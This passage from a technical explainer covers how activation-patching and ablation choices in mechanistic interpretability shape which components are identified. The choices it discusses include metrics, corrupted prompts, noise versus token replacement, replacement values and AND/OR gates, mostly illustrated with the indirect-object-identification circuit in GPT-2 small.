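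A metric that measures relative change in probability can exaggerate such a pattern further. For a study of arithmetic, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues devised a score that includes the change in the correct answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. This ratio is 9 if a patch raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, but only 1 if a patch raises it from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the second increase is about eleven times as large. When Zhang and Nanda applied the score to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, they saw an extremely sharp peak in certain layers. They attribute the peak to the tiny denominator, which magnifies the differences between layers.

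### The case for the logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and advise against probability, partly because probability missed negative heads. Their other reason, much the same as the one TransformerLens gives, is that the logit difference excludes a head that raises the logits of all names. They consider such a head important to the model but think it "should not be viewed as part of the IOI circuit".

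The argument holds only if producing a name is not part of the task. A model that always preferred "Mary" to "John", but preferred "the" to both, would get a perfect result on the logit difference and never output the indirect object. GPT-2 small has a milder form of this problem. Its average logit difference of 3.56 means that when it outputs one of the two names, it chooses the correct one about 97% of the time. The correct name's average probability is lower, at 49%, mostly because the model also gives probability to other words, which the logit difference leaves out.

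The narrower capacity is still worth studying, because models have to predict names in many sentences that have no indirect object, and heads that help with this in general would reveal little about how GPT-2 small uses the repetition of "John". A researcher studying that use should measure the choice between the names, but one studying how the model completes the sentence needs to include the all-names head as well. Researchers have to choose a metric before they have any patching results, so they cannot use those results to decide which capacity is the right one to explain.

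Switching to probability would not always add the all-names head to the circuit. If a name should follow both the clean and corrupted prompts, the head may behave the same way on both and, as Zhang and Nanda note, not show up under any metric. To find it, a researcher also needs a corrupted prompt that changes the head's behavior, such as one that no name should follow.

The logit difference also depends on the choice of wrong answer. In a multiple-choice question with four options, a head may help by lowering the logits of two wrong options, and comparing the correct option with only the third wrong option would miss this effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the average change over all four options. This metric includes the suppression of any wrong option, and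 a shift that affects all four options equally still cancels out.

### Gradual and all-or-nothing metrics

Heimersheim and Nanda give a different argument for the logit difference, based on how a transformer works. Because the final vector is the sum of the components' outputs, each output changes the logits by a fixed amount, apart from the rescaling in layer normalization. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name contributes 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do. Its effect on probability depends on the token's initial probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 20% to about 65%.

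They concede that the argument has limits, since a component's output may depend on what earlier components contributed. The argument also covers only what a head adds directly to the final vector, while much of an early head's effect reaches the output through later heads.

Accuracy is a more extreme case, because it measures only whether the correct answer ranks first. Suppose that the correct answer is "Mary", that "John" leads it by 2.5 logits in a corrupted run, and that three heads each add 1 to the logit of "Mary". Restoring any one head leaves "John" ahead, so all three score zero when tested individually. If a researcher has already restored two of them, restoring the third changes the answer to "Mary", and that head appears solely responsible. The logit difference gives each head the same credit whether or not the others have been restored.

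Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate these differences with GPT-2 medium and a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. As they patch successive layers, the rank of the correct answer jumps near layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of its last competitors, and is flat elsewhere. The answer's probability jumps near layer 17, although the logit difference increases only modestly there. The log probability stops rising after layer 17, once the correct answer is the model's top choice, though the logit difference can keep growing. A researcher could locate the decisive step in different layers depending on the metric.

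For this reason, they prefer gradual metrics for finding components, but they accept accuracy for checking a finished circuit, since it may be what people ultimately care about. The library from Seth and colleagues similarly offers the logit difference and the KL divergence for finding circuits and accuracy for reporting.

A patch that merely damages the model can also improve the logit difference. Suppose "Mary" leads by 3 in the clean run and "John" leads by 3 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model so badly that every token gets the same logit raises the logit difference from −3 to 0, which the normalized formula counts as restoring half the behavior. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the probability of "Mary" would be only about 0.00002, and the patch would not appear to have helped by that measure. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers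 separately to see whether the correct one gained or the wrong one lost.

### What the KL divergence adds

The KL divergence does not require the researcher to pick a wrong answer, and it penalizes a circuit for leaving out negative heads, which work against the helpful ones. Under the logit difference, a circuit with only half of the helpful heads can match the full model if it also omits the negative heads. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem in judging circuits. They note that Conmy and colleagues proposed the KL divergence to address it because the metric counts deviations in either direction. Whether an automated search finds the negative heads also depends on its other settings.

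However, the KL divergence also tracks many changes that may have nothing to do with the task. In the three-token example, it ranks head A above head B because A changes the balance between names and "the". On a full vocabulary, it also responds to changes in the balance between "the" and "them", to the extent that the model gives those words any probability. A circuit may need more components to reproduce all of these changes. In *IBCircuit* (2026), which evaluates circuits under several metrics, adding components continued to lower the KL divergence when the logit difference was already large.

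Measuring distance from a single distribution can also mislead because it ignores direction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether it refuses a request, points out that a patch can move the output far from one of the two runs being compared without moving it toward the other. Ordinary KL divergence may then assign high importance to a connection that pushes the output away from both runs. The paper proposes subtracting the distance to one run from the distance to the other. This directional version gave similar results to the logit difference, which the paper keeps as its main metric.

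Rounding errors can also overwhelm the scores of unimportant edges, which are extremely small because the KL divergence between two similar distributions shrinks roughly with the square of the difference between them. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, recalculated the scores of 32,477 edges in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. With the usual 32-bit numbers, 19% of the scores from a standard library were either negative, which is mathematically impossible, or off by more than 10%. The share was 46% for the greater-than task and 59% for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

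These errors affected scores below about one millionth, and correcting them did not change the 1,000 highest-scoring edges. They can change which weak edges a researcher keeps, but not findings about the main components. The errors are more serious at lower precision. With 16-bit numbers, only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in GPT-2 medium were correct. Yang and colleagues fixed nearly all the errors by calculating the divergence directly from the logits with a more stable formula.

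### How often the choice matters

Some experiments give nearly the same results under very different metrics. *Weight Patching* (2026) looks for the heads and neurons through which a model follows instructions. It compares the KL divergence with a metric that measures how closely an internal vector matches a reference, without using the model's output. Both metrics identify almost the same heads and neurons. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that, for complete circuits, the KL divergence was highly correlated with the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's view that the metric matters less for checking a circuit than for finding its parts. They suggest calculating several metrics for every patch, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most where the metrics conflict.

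A much larger comparison, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), found more disagreement. It searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings. The metric helped decide how many edges a circuit needed to count as adequate. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers the behavior mainly depends on and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. This fell to 59% when both used the same metric. Fixing any other single setting, such as the ablation method or the corrupted prompts, lowered the 73% by at most about 3 percentage points.

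The four metrics in that comparison were the logit difference, the KL divergence, a "sufficiency" score for how well the circuit works alone, and a "comprehensiveness" score for how much the output degrades without it. Mahale's rule yielded no adequate circuit in 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency, but in only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness. As a result, more than half of the surviving circuits came from comprehensiveness, and the 73% figure partly reflects this imbalance. Comparing only circuits of the same size reduced the disagreement to 27%, a larger drop than fixing the metric produced. The metric itself explained less than 1% of the variation in circuit size, while the interaction between the ablation method and the corrupted prompts explained 79%.

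## How the corrupted prompt selects components

Whatever the metric, a component scores zero if it has the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts. Méloux and colleagues define a component's score in a noising experiment as

score = Y(clean prompt, corrupted activation) − Y(clean prompt, clean activation)

Here Y is the metric, and the two terms differ only in the activation of the component under test. If the activations are identical, the score is zero. If they differ slightly, the score is roughly the difference multiplied by the metric's sensitivity to that component. Researchers decide which activations differ, and by how much, when they write the corrupted prompt.

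Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" cannot find components that register that the answer should be a country.

### Three corruptions of one sentence

The IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" contains three names that a researcher can change. The table shows three ways to change them.

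| Corruption | Corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the repeated name | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name occurs twice, where it first occurs, and the answer | The first clause, and the fact that a name occurs twice |
| Replace the names in the first clause | When Alice and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to | The names in the first clause, and whether any name occurs twice | "John" in the second clause, and the grammar |
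| Replace all the names | When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to | Every name, and whether any name occurs twice | The grammar, the place and the object |

Suppose the researcher changes which name is repeated. An attention head in GPT-2 small can draw only on the current and earlier positions, so every activation before the name in the second clause is identical in the two runs. The previous token heads therefore score zero, although the induction heads depend on their output at "went". A head that responded only to the fact that some name occurs twice would also score zero. The duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads can receive nonzero scores because they carry information about where the repeated name first occurs. The name movers and negative name movers can too, since they attend to "Mary" on one prompt and to "John" on the other.

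Replacing the names in the first clause changes more. No name occurs twice any longer, so activations can differ in every class of head in the circuit. Yet denoising will barely reveal most of these heads, because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head steers the name movers away from the second name again, but they then copy "Alice". To raise the logit of "Mary", the researcher has to restore a head whose output already carries that name, such as a name mover. Noising doesn't have this limit, because the clean prompt still contains "Mary". Removing the S-inhibition signal makes the name movers attend more to "John", which lowers the logit difference.

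Replacing all the names limits denoising in the same way. In noising, it reveals the most of the three corruptions, because it also changes the output of heads that merely carry the second clause's name to the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues used this combination in their path patching and found every class of head in the intact model's circuit. It may still miss a head that raises the logits of all names, since a name should follow every prompt in the table.

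The corrupted prompt can leave the correct answer unchanged. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still calls for "Mary", but the repeated name now comes first. According to the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the S-inhibition heads, patching in the reversed position signal while leaving the name signal intact should give a logit difference of −2.31 + 0.99, or −1.32. The model would then favor "John", although it favors "Mary" on both unpatched prompts. A name mover outputs "Mary" on both prompts, so patching it should change little. This comparison would therefore identify the S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them, but miss the name movers, which write the answer.

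### The tokens to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda's denoising results, measured by logit difference, fit this reasoning. Swapping the repeated name revealed induction and S-inhibition heads but only one name mover. Replacing the names in the first clause revealed all three name movers but no induction or S-inhibition heads. Switching from the first corruption to the second removed four heads from the list and added two, though the model, metric and cutoff stayed the same.

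The S-inhibition heads disappear because the corrupted prompt lacks "Mary". The outputs of name movers 9.6 and 10.0 do differ between the two prompts, so their absence after the swap is likely due to the cutoff. Restoring one S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, while restoring one name mover returns only that head's share of the answer. The S-inhibition heads' larger effects also raise the cutoff, so an important name mover can fall below it.

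Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of tokens when a prompt contains more than one relevant word. Together, the two experiments detected nine of the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found with path patching, a more precise method. The experiments missed the other 17 heads, but neither produced a false detection.

A researcher can also choose which tokens to change so as to separate two parts of a task. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the letter attached to the correct answer or the content of that answer. Swapping the letter traces how the model connects an answer to its label, and swapping the content traces how it settles on an answer. The corrupted prompt, according to the study, "essentially defines the task". MIB, a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits, therefore supplies a fixed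 corrupted version of every prompt, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). This makes the methods' scores comparable, but every score still depends on the differences the benchmark's designers chose.

### Random noise instead of another word

In their work on factual recall, Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the vectors that represent the relevant tokens. With this method, researchers don't need to find a replacement word with the same number of tokens, but the resulting vectors don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

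Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement on 500 IOI prompts. They corrupted only the second occurrence of the subject, either by swapping in the other name or by adding noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. They then restored the output of one attention head at a time. The table shows how many heads of each class they detected. They counted two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, fewer than the full circuit contains.

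| Corruption | Metric | Name movers | Duplicate token | S-inhibition | Negative name movers | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
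| Token replacement | KL divergence | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Under the logit difference, noise and token replacement detected the same heads except for the duplicate token head 3.0, which only noise detected. The results differed more under the other two metrics, where noise failed to detect name mover 9.9 and S-inhibition head 8.10. When the researchers corrupted the names in the first clause, both methods detected the same five heads under the logit difference. On this task and with this metric, which tokens they corrupted mattered more than how they corrupted them.

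Token replacement and noise differed more on the greater-than task. Under the logit difference, each detected five helpful heads in GPT-2 small, but only three heads were the same, and noise added three harmful ones. One of these, head 6.1, counted as helpful when the researchers measured probability instead. Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results on this task as extremely noisy and inconsistent with earlier studies of the circuit.

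For factual recall, the choice of corruption affected how sharply the computation seemed to concentrate in certain layers. The researchers restored groups of MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL at the last token of a fact's subject. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect of restoring the blocks peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced tokens instead, the peak was far less noticeable, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. Across different numbers of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. A researcher who relied on noise would therefore have stronger grounds for saying that these blocks have the function of recalling facts.

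Token replacement can also produce sharper peaks than noise does. When GPT-J solved addition and subtraction problems, the peaks were up to four times sharper with token replacement, while the two methods gave nearly the same results on multiplication. The results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still recover the correct completion, so the corruption may fail to remove the behavior that researchers want to restore.

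### Different information or a disturbed model

Two corruptions can yield different components because they change different information, in which case both results can be correct. They can also do so because one of them pushes the model into states that ordinary text does not produce. The result from that corruption may then describe how the model's parts behave under disturbance instead of how they contribute to the task.

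Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs the model, and they present three observations as tentative evidence. The first concerns head 0.10, which under noise counted as harmful by both probability and KL divergence and had a weaker negative effect by logit difference. A positive effect was expected, because on clean prompts the head attends from the second "John" to the first and helps signal the repetition. Under noise, this attention pattern largely disappears. The head is in the first layer and receives the noisy vectors directly, which could explain why it stops working in the corrupted run. It is less clear why restoring its clean output would make the model worse.

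On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the repeated name preserved this pattern, with the two names exchanging roles. With noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the original correct name and 0.21 on the first occurrence of the subject. This is weak evidence of a malfunction, because a natural prompt in which no name occurs twice would also provide little basis for attending to one name over another.

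In a further experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which normally determine where the name movers attend. This recovered the whole gap in the logit difference when the prompt had been corrupted by token replacement (a normalized score of 1.04), but only about half when it had been corrupted by noise (0.49). With noise, the name movers also did not regain their usual attention. If noise had removed only the information that the S-inhibition heads supply, restoring those heads should have been enough. Zhang and Nanda infer that noise also sends other corrupted information to the name movers. They recommend token replacement wherever possible and accept noise where no suitable replacement word exists.

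Méloux and colleagues varied the amount of noise from 0.01 to 5 and searched for a new circuit in GPT-2 small at each level. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. This overlap varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. They interpret each level as a different experimental question, since components that respond to a small change in the input may differ from those that respond to a large one. But stronger noise also takes the model further from ordinary inputs, so either effect could explain a change in the circuit. They recommend reporting results over a range of noise levels.

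Token replacement does not fully remove the problem, because a patched run combines activations from two prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose that a pair of activations always stays within a distance of 1 from the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so never occurs in normal use.

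Grant and colleagues consider such a departure harmless if it does not affect later computation. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which can give the expected answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The harm also depends on what the researcher claims. A departure that later layers cancel out does not affect claims about the final output, but it may invalidate claims about the layers in between.

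Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect the pernicious cases. They planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. The distance between a patched activation and its nearest natural neighbors poorly predicted whether a successful intervention had used a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, it did worse than chance in every model.

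Liu and Chen also examined unmodified models and found little sign of such pathways in GPT-2 small and two Pythia language models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units operating outside their normal range. The rate reached about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B for one kind of intervention, which they had optimized to change the answer without using the directions that normally carry the relevant information. These results are reassuring about patching between natural prompts in the smaller models, though the test can miss unnatural combinations of units that are each within their normal range. They did not test Gaussian noise on the input, so the low rates do not resolve Zhang and Nanda's concern about it.

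### Four ways to corrupt a protein sequence

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because its corruptions all target the same information. The paper studies protein models, which process sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as GPT-2 processes words. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to fill it in using the other copy.

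To find the components responsible, they corrupted the intact copy and left the copy with the gap unchanged. They used four strategies:

- **Similar substitution** replaces amino acids with those that most readily take their place in evolution, which preserves much of the segment's biochemical character.
- **Dissimilar substitution** replaces them with the least likely substitutes.
- **Shuffling** keeps the same amino acids but changes their order.
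- **Masking** replaces them with a token that carries no identity.

All four corruption strategies made the model much worse at filling the gap. Applying the same corruption to a control segment elsewhere in the protein reduced performance much less, which indicates that the model relied on the repeated copy and was not merely reacting to a damaged sequence. Pomerants and colleagues then searched for circuits in ESM-3, a 1.4-billion-parameter model. For each strategy, they added attention heads and MLP blocks in order of estimated importance until the circuit reached 85% faithfulness.

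Similar substitution produced the smallest circuits, especially for copies that were not identical. The circuits from the other strategies contained most of the components in these smaller circuits. Circuits remained about as faithful when the researchers evaluated them with a different strategy from the one used to find them. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corruption "affects circuit compactness more than the underlying mechanism". They attribute the smaller circuits to a better ranking of the components that identify repeats.

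The ranking might improve because patching measures how components differ between the original and corrupted inputs. A similar substitute shares many properties with the original amino acid, so components that respond to those properties change little and receive low scores. Masking removes those properties as well as the amino acid's identity, so more components can pass the threshold. Some of the extra components may contribute to the prediction without helping to match the two copies.

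The shared mechanism is consistent with the IOI results. All four protein strategies disrupt the same segment, so the model loses the same source for the answer. The IOI corruptions change different names, and in a denoising experiment some of them remove the correct name from the prompt. This difference would explain why the protein circuits share a core while the IOI experiments detect different classes of heads.

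The mechanism seemed the same under both corruptions at the level of whole heads and MLP blocks, but individual neurons inside the MLP blocks were less stable. Of the neurons that the researchers had identified with similar substitution, 83.29% reappeared when they used shuffling, which is also a reasonable corruption. Among those that responded to biological groupings of amino acids, 73.5% reappeared.

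Comparing lists of components can also exaggerate a disagreement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the words in a copying task were and found that circuits with different edges could carry out the same computation. The protein researchers' test of each circuit under the other corruptions helps to distinguish differences in what the circuits contain from differences in what they can do.

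### Causes that one comparison misses

Even a well-chosen corrupted prompt can leave out components that contribute to the behavior. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without the cause. His main example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Removing just one rock would not have saved the bottle, so by this test neither rock made a difference.

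Noising one component at a time finds nothing when another component supplies the same signal, a case philosophers call overdetermination. The backup name movers illustrate a related problem called preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle had she not thrown. Mueller thinks preemption is easier to uncover, because researchers can disable the components they have found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. In overdetermination, where the causes act simultaneously, researchers do not know which set of components to disable.

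Hall also argues that counterfactual dependence does not always carry through a chain of events. In one example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived had there been no boulder. The IOI experiment with new names in the first clause has a similar structure. The S-inhibition heads affect where the name movers attend, and the name movers affect the logit of "Mary". Yet restoring an S-inhibition head has little effect on that logit, because the prompt no longer contains "Mary". A researcher who keeps only components that affect the final output will miss the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers.

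Mueller demonstrates this trade-off in a small Pythia model that continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found an internal feature that promotes the next number, but its circuit did not explain how that feature arose. Mueller kept the search method but changed the target from the model's output to that feature's activation. This revealed earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may matter only for the texts in that sample. Including local influences makes an explanation more complete, but it can fill the circuit with details of little general importance.

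For redundant causes, he recommends removing a component's signal when it is active and injecting the signal when it is not. This extends Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use both noising and denoising. He also recommends more varied prompts. Suppose one component detects geographical terms and another detects political terms, and both help the model predict a country's name. On a narrow set of prompts, they may always be active together and appear redundant. Prompts that contain only one kind of term can distinguish them.

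Mueller argues that missing even a few components matters, because some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others and the omissions could therefore bias the whole picture. He also addresses the objection that effects in neural networks are gradual, whereas a bottle either breaks or does not. He answers that researchers usually apply a cutoff in the end, which sorts components into causes and non-causes. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects often add up, and each has a measurable effect of its own.

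Later work mostly accepts the problem. *Skill Path* (2024) treats both preemption and the broken chains as pitfalls of existing methods for finding circuits. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that every theory that defines causes through interventions has to deal with redundant and overlapping causes. It also discusses the requirement that an intervention meant to change one property should leave the model's information about other properties approximately intact, a control that applies to corrupted prompts as well.

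*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem mathematically. It shows that a patching score includes both the effect that passes through the patched component and interaction effects, which reflect how much that component's influence depends on the states of other components. The paper proves that these interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and are negligible when the output changes almost in proportion to the activations.

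A small example shows why the distance matters. Suppose two components have activations *a* and *b*, and the metric is

Y = *a* + *b* + *ab*

Both activations are 1 on the clean prompt, so Y is 3. If both are 0 on the corrupted prompt, noising *a* lowers Y from 3 to 1, an effect of 2, while denoising *a* raises Y from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. If a milder corruption gives both activations a value of 0.9, noising *a* lowers Y from 3 to 2.8, and denoising it raises Y from 2.61 to 2.8. The effects are 0.20 and 0.19, so noising and denoising almost agree. The change in each activation is ten times smaller than before, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is a hundred times smaller.

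A corrupted prompt that stays close to the clean one gives scores that depend less on the state of the other components, but it also leaves more of the circuit unchanged, so those parts go undetected. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring what individual components track. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wider set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to process. Researchers can then noise all the components outside the circuit together and check whether the behavior remains.

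## How the ablation method selects components

To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and see whether the behavior remains. They choose what replaces each removed activation and whether to remove whole components or single edges. These choices affect which components appear necessary and how well a finished circuit scores.

### What each replacement value removes

Suppose an attention head outputs a single number, which is 12 when the first name in an IOI prompt is the repeated one and 8 when the second name is. The output has a constant part, 10, and a signal of +2 or −2 that depends on the prompt. The three common ablation methods would do the following on a prompt where the head outputs 12.

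| Method | Replacement | Deletes | Preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The signal and the constant part | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | 10 | The signal | The constant part |
| Resample ablation, using a prompt that repeats the other name | 8 | The signal, and puts the opposite one in its place | The constant part |

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, including the part that stays constant across prompts. This can disrupt later components that rely on the constant part, even when that part is unrelated to the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider mean and resample ablation more principled because they remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts.

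Unlike mean ablation, resample ablation can give a model evidence for a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested whether the model Pythia-2.8B could recall if an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With resample ablation it was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model received the signal for that sport. A circuit tested with resample ablation therefore has to overcome evidence for a wrong answer as well as supply the right one.

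Zero ablation also tends to shorten the final vector, which layer normalization then scales up. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it helped most. Resample ablation of this head shortened the vector on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. Zero ablation of another head in the same model could raise the logit of the correct token, although the head had been contributing to that logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation for this reason.

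The replacement value does not always change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed entire circuits for six tasks from five models and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation. However, they had already selected the components by another method, which compares clean and corrupted prompts. Their result supports using either value to measure the damage from removing a large set of components, but the choice of value could still affect which individual components ablation selects.

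### Six choices in an ablation experiment

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify. The last column of the table gives the options that Wang and colleagues used to test the finished IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Heads and MLP blocks, the separate inputs of each head, neurons, or learned features | Heads |
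| What to intervene on | Nodes (whole components), edges, or complete paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, or Gaussian noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones | Specific positions |
| Direction | Ablate activations in a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run | Ablate in a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

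Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. The choice of metric is separate from these six.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one of them. Ablating a complete path is even more specific, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

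The direction and the set together determine what the experiment should show:

- **Ablate the circuit in a clean run.** The behavior should disappear.
- **Ablate everything else in a clean run.** The behavior should remain.
- **Restore the circuit in a corrupted run.** The behavior should return.
- **Restore everything else in a corrupted run.** The behavior should stay absent.

Ablating everything outside the circuit and restoring the circuit in a corrupted run both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behavior, but the second test is easier to pass. A restored head sends its clean output to all later components, including those outside the circuit, so the right answer can reach the output along edges that the circuit omits. Ablating every edge outside the circuit in a clean run blocks those paths.

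### AND gates and OR gates

Noising misses components that can replace each other, and denoising misses components that only work together. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a component C that receives input from A and B. In the table, 1 means a clean activation and 0 means a corrupted one.

| A | B | How the state arises | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clean run | 1 | 1 |
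| 0 | 1 | Noise A, or denoise B | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Noise B, or denoise A | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts with both inputs on and turns one off, while denoising starts with both off and turns one on. With an AND gate, only noising changes the output C, so noising detects both inputs and denoising detects neither. With an OR gate, only denoising changes C, so denoising detects both inputs and noising detects neither.

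An AND gate can also span several layers. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behavior. Denoising one part at a time identifies only the neuron and misses the head, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of all the earlier steps.

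Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input makes its own contribution. Using *a* and *b* for the two inputs, the gates are

AND: C = *ab*

OR: C = *a* + *b* − *ab*

ADDER: C = *a* + *b*

Chen and colleagues search for a circuit once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the results. They assign edges that only noising finds to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds to OR gates, and edges that both find to ADDER gates.

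Chen and colleagues applied this sorting to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The edges entering an OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same role, while those entering an AND gate typically came from components with different roles. This fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable components. However, the sorting depends on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep about the same number of edges from both searches, which is a convention rather than something they measured in the network.

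Many automated searches noise one edge at a time and remove those that seem unnecessary. If A and B are inputs to an OR gate, such a search can remove A without any effect. B then becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead, so the search order determines which of the two equivalent components counts as functional.

Searching for small circuits makes such omissions more likely, because a circuit can be faithful with only one input of each OR gate. Chen and colleagues modified three search methods to use noising and denoising together. Removing the resulting circuits from the model did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined methods found more of the redundant components. When the researchers instead kept only the circuit, both kinds of circuit matched the full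 model about equally well, so an ordinary faithfulness score would not have revealed the difference.

### The IOI circuit's changing score

Miller and colleagues tested the published IOI circuit under different combinations of the six choices. They expressed the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it favors the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. In the new tests, the same circuit's scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

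Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of distinguishing the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the scores.

When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%. They find this concerning because this test comes closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, a set of heads that communicate through particular edges at particular positions. Node ablation lets the heads in the circuit influence one another through any edge, including edges outside the proposal. Ablating those outside edges made the circuit favor the correct name more than the full model does, so some of them probably reduce the full model's preference for that name.

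Edges outside the circuit can also improve performance. On a copying task in Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing edges of the selected components, instead of only the edges the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Node ablation can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the proposed edges perform, and researchers cannot correct the score with a fixed adjustment.

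The IOI score also varied between prompts. It was consistently higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") than when it came second. For prompts of the same type, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

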